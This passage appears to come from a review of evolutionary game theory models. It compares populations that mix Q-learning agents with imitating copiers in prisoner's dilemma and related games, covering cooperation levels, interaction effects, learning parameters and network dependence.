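Random switching removed the optimum. As long as players used tit-for-tat often enough, but with a probability below 1, everyone eventually cooperated because no pair stayed locked in defection. Within that range, the probability affected only how long this took. In this model, neither rule can bring defection back once everyone cooperates, so adding a small rate of random actions would be an important test.

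Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, mixed Q-learners with players they also call tit-for-tat, but these players copy the last action of one randomly chosen neighbour, regardless of that neighbour's payoff. This is the voter model from the contest of update rules, and it closely resembles the Fermi rule at infinite K. The study can therefore be read as mixing Q-learning with extremely noisy copying.

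The game was a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1. A population of only Q-learners cooperated 29 per cent of the time, and one of only noisy copiers stayed near its starting level of 50 per cent. When players could not switch between the two rules, cooperation was almost complete if copiers made up more than 80 per cent of the population but not all of it. Mixed populations also cooperated more than either pure population when players switched rules at random, and when they switched whenever their payoff fell.

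Learners who value the future have good reason to cooperate with such neighbours. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 0.1 per neighbour, or 0.4 in total. Each of the four neighbours has a one-in-four chance of copying the learner in the next round, so cooperating brings one additional cooperating neighbour on average. That neighbour adds 1.1 to the learner's payoff, or 0.99 after discounting at γ = 0.9. At low K this would fail among defectors, who would hardly ever copy the learner because it earns −0.4 by cooperating while they each earn 1.1.

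Fixed types and random switching can produce very different levels of cooperation even when the average share of each rule is the same. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, mixed Q-learners with conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if enough players in their neighbourhood do. When that threshold was three of five players, counting the player itself, cooperation with fixed types peaked at about 30 per cent conditional cooperators, where it was higher than in either pure population, and then declined smoothly as their share rose. Under random switching, cooperation dropped abruptly from 75 to 25 per cent when the average share of conditional cooperators reached about 33 per cent, and to zero at about 41 per cent.

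### Adding features of learning to a copying rule

A blended rule can help identify which feature of learning matters. In *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies* (2007), Wang, Szalay and colleagues started from "imitate the best" and added two features of Q-learning, one at a time. They used a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T between 3 and 6.

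Under the original rule, moving 37 of a network's 900 links completely changed the level of cooperation, while Q-learners cooperated at a similar level on very different networks. Wang and colleagues then let copiers compare payoffs accumulated over all past rounds. Cooperation rose but still depended heavily on the network. It depended much less on the network when copiers also had a small probability of doing the opposite of their role model. Below T = 3.8, these copiers cooperated more than Q-learners. Memory and occasional random choices reproduced much of the effect of Q-learning, although players still copied one another and did not estimate future rewards.

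In *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs* (2020), players compare their payoff with an aspiration level to decide whether to imitate a neighbour. This rule describes people who imitate others only when dissatisfied. But it has no mixing share that a modeller can set to zero to recover the ordinary Fermi rule.

### The share of learners as a controlled comparison

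If each agent is permanently either a copier or a learner, the share of learners can vary continuously, and the pure Fermi population is the case where it is zero. A modeller can start from a Fermi baseline that matches earlier results and replace 1, 10 or 50 per cent of the copiers with learners, while keeping the same game, network and method of counting payoffs. Copiers and learners also play one another in the mixed population, so the modeller can see how each type responds to the other.

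Amaral and Javarone measure this interaction as the mixture's cooperation level minus the average of the two pure populations' levels, weighted by the share of each type. The difference would be zero if the types did not influence each other. In the well-mixed example at T = 1.2, a half-and-half population cooperates 30 per cent of the time and the weighted average is 17 per cent, so the interaction adds 13 percentage points. In the tit-for-tat mixture at b = 1.2, it adds about 60 points at the optimum. In some stag hunts on the lattice, cooperation in populations with 20 per cent introspective players was as much as 80 points below the weighted average.

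Learners still differ from copiers in several ways at once. A useful control would replace the learners with players who cooperate at random, at the learners' average rate. If the copiers then cooperated as much as before, their level of cooperation would not depend on how the learners choose when to cooperate.

The comparison also requires the modeller to set the share of players using each rule. In other models, the simulation determines this share. In *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas* (2018), players could adopt one another's update rules as well as their strategies, and the results differed significantly from those with a mixture fixed by the modeller. *Imitate or innovate* (2018) reports that the success of copying against innovation depended sensitively on the payoffs, and that the advantage could switch between them repeatedly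 as a single parameter varied.

### What the best mixture depends on

The effect of mixing can depend on K, on how the learners learn and on the network. Ma and colleagues found an intermediate optimum on a square lattice, a random network and a scale-free network, but kept K at 0.025. Amaral and Javarone also used several networks and a single K. In their study, the harmful mixtures occur near the critical temptation for copiers. This threshold depends on K, so the range of temptations where mixing is harmful would probably shift with K too. That range also differs between networks at the same K, and extends to about T = 1.25 on the triangular lattice.

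Studies disagree on which learning parameters favor cooperation. In the snowdrift mixture, a higher learning rate α and a lower discount factor γ increased cooperation, whereas Q-learners in the public goods game needed a small α and a large γ. The difference between the games may explain this, since cooperating in a snowdrift game can bring an immediate benefit. When Du and colleagues added reputation to the reward in a weak prisoner's dilemma, intermediate values of both parameters produced the most cooperation.

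Giving every learner the same α can also determine the result. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), players gradually adjust their responses to a partner's last action to raise their own payoff. The population ended in unconditional defection when all players had the same learning rate, but when rates varied, it settled on generous forms of tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgive a defection, and earned nearly the highest possible average payoff. A mixed population with one type of learner may therefore cooperate less than one with more varied learners.

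Few studies of mixed populations vary the share of learners, the learning rate α, K and the network together. Testing five values each of the share, α and K on three networks would require repeated runs for 375 combinations.
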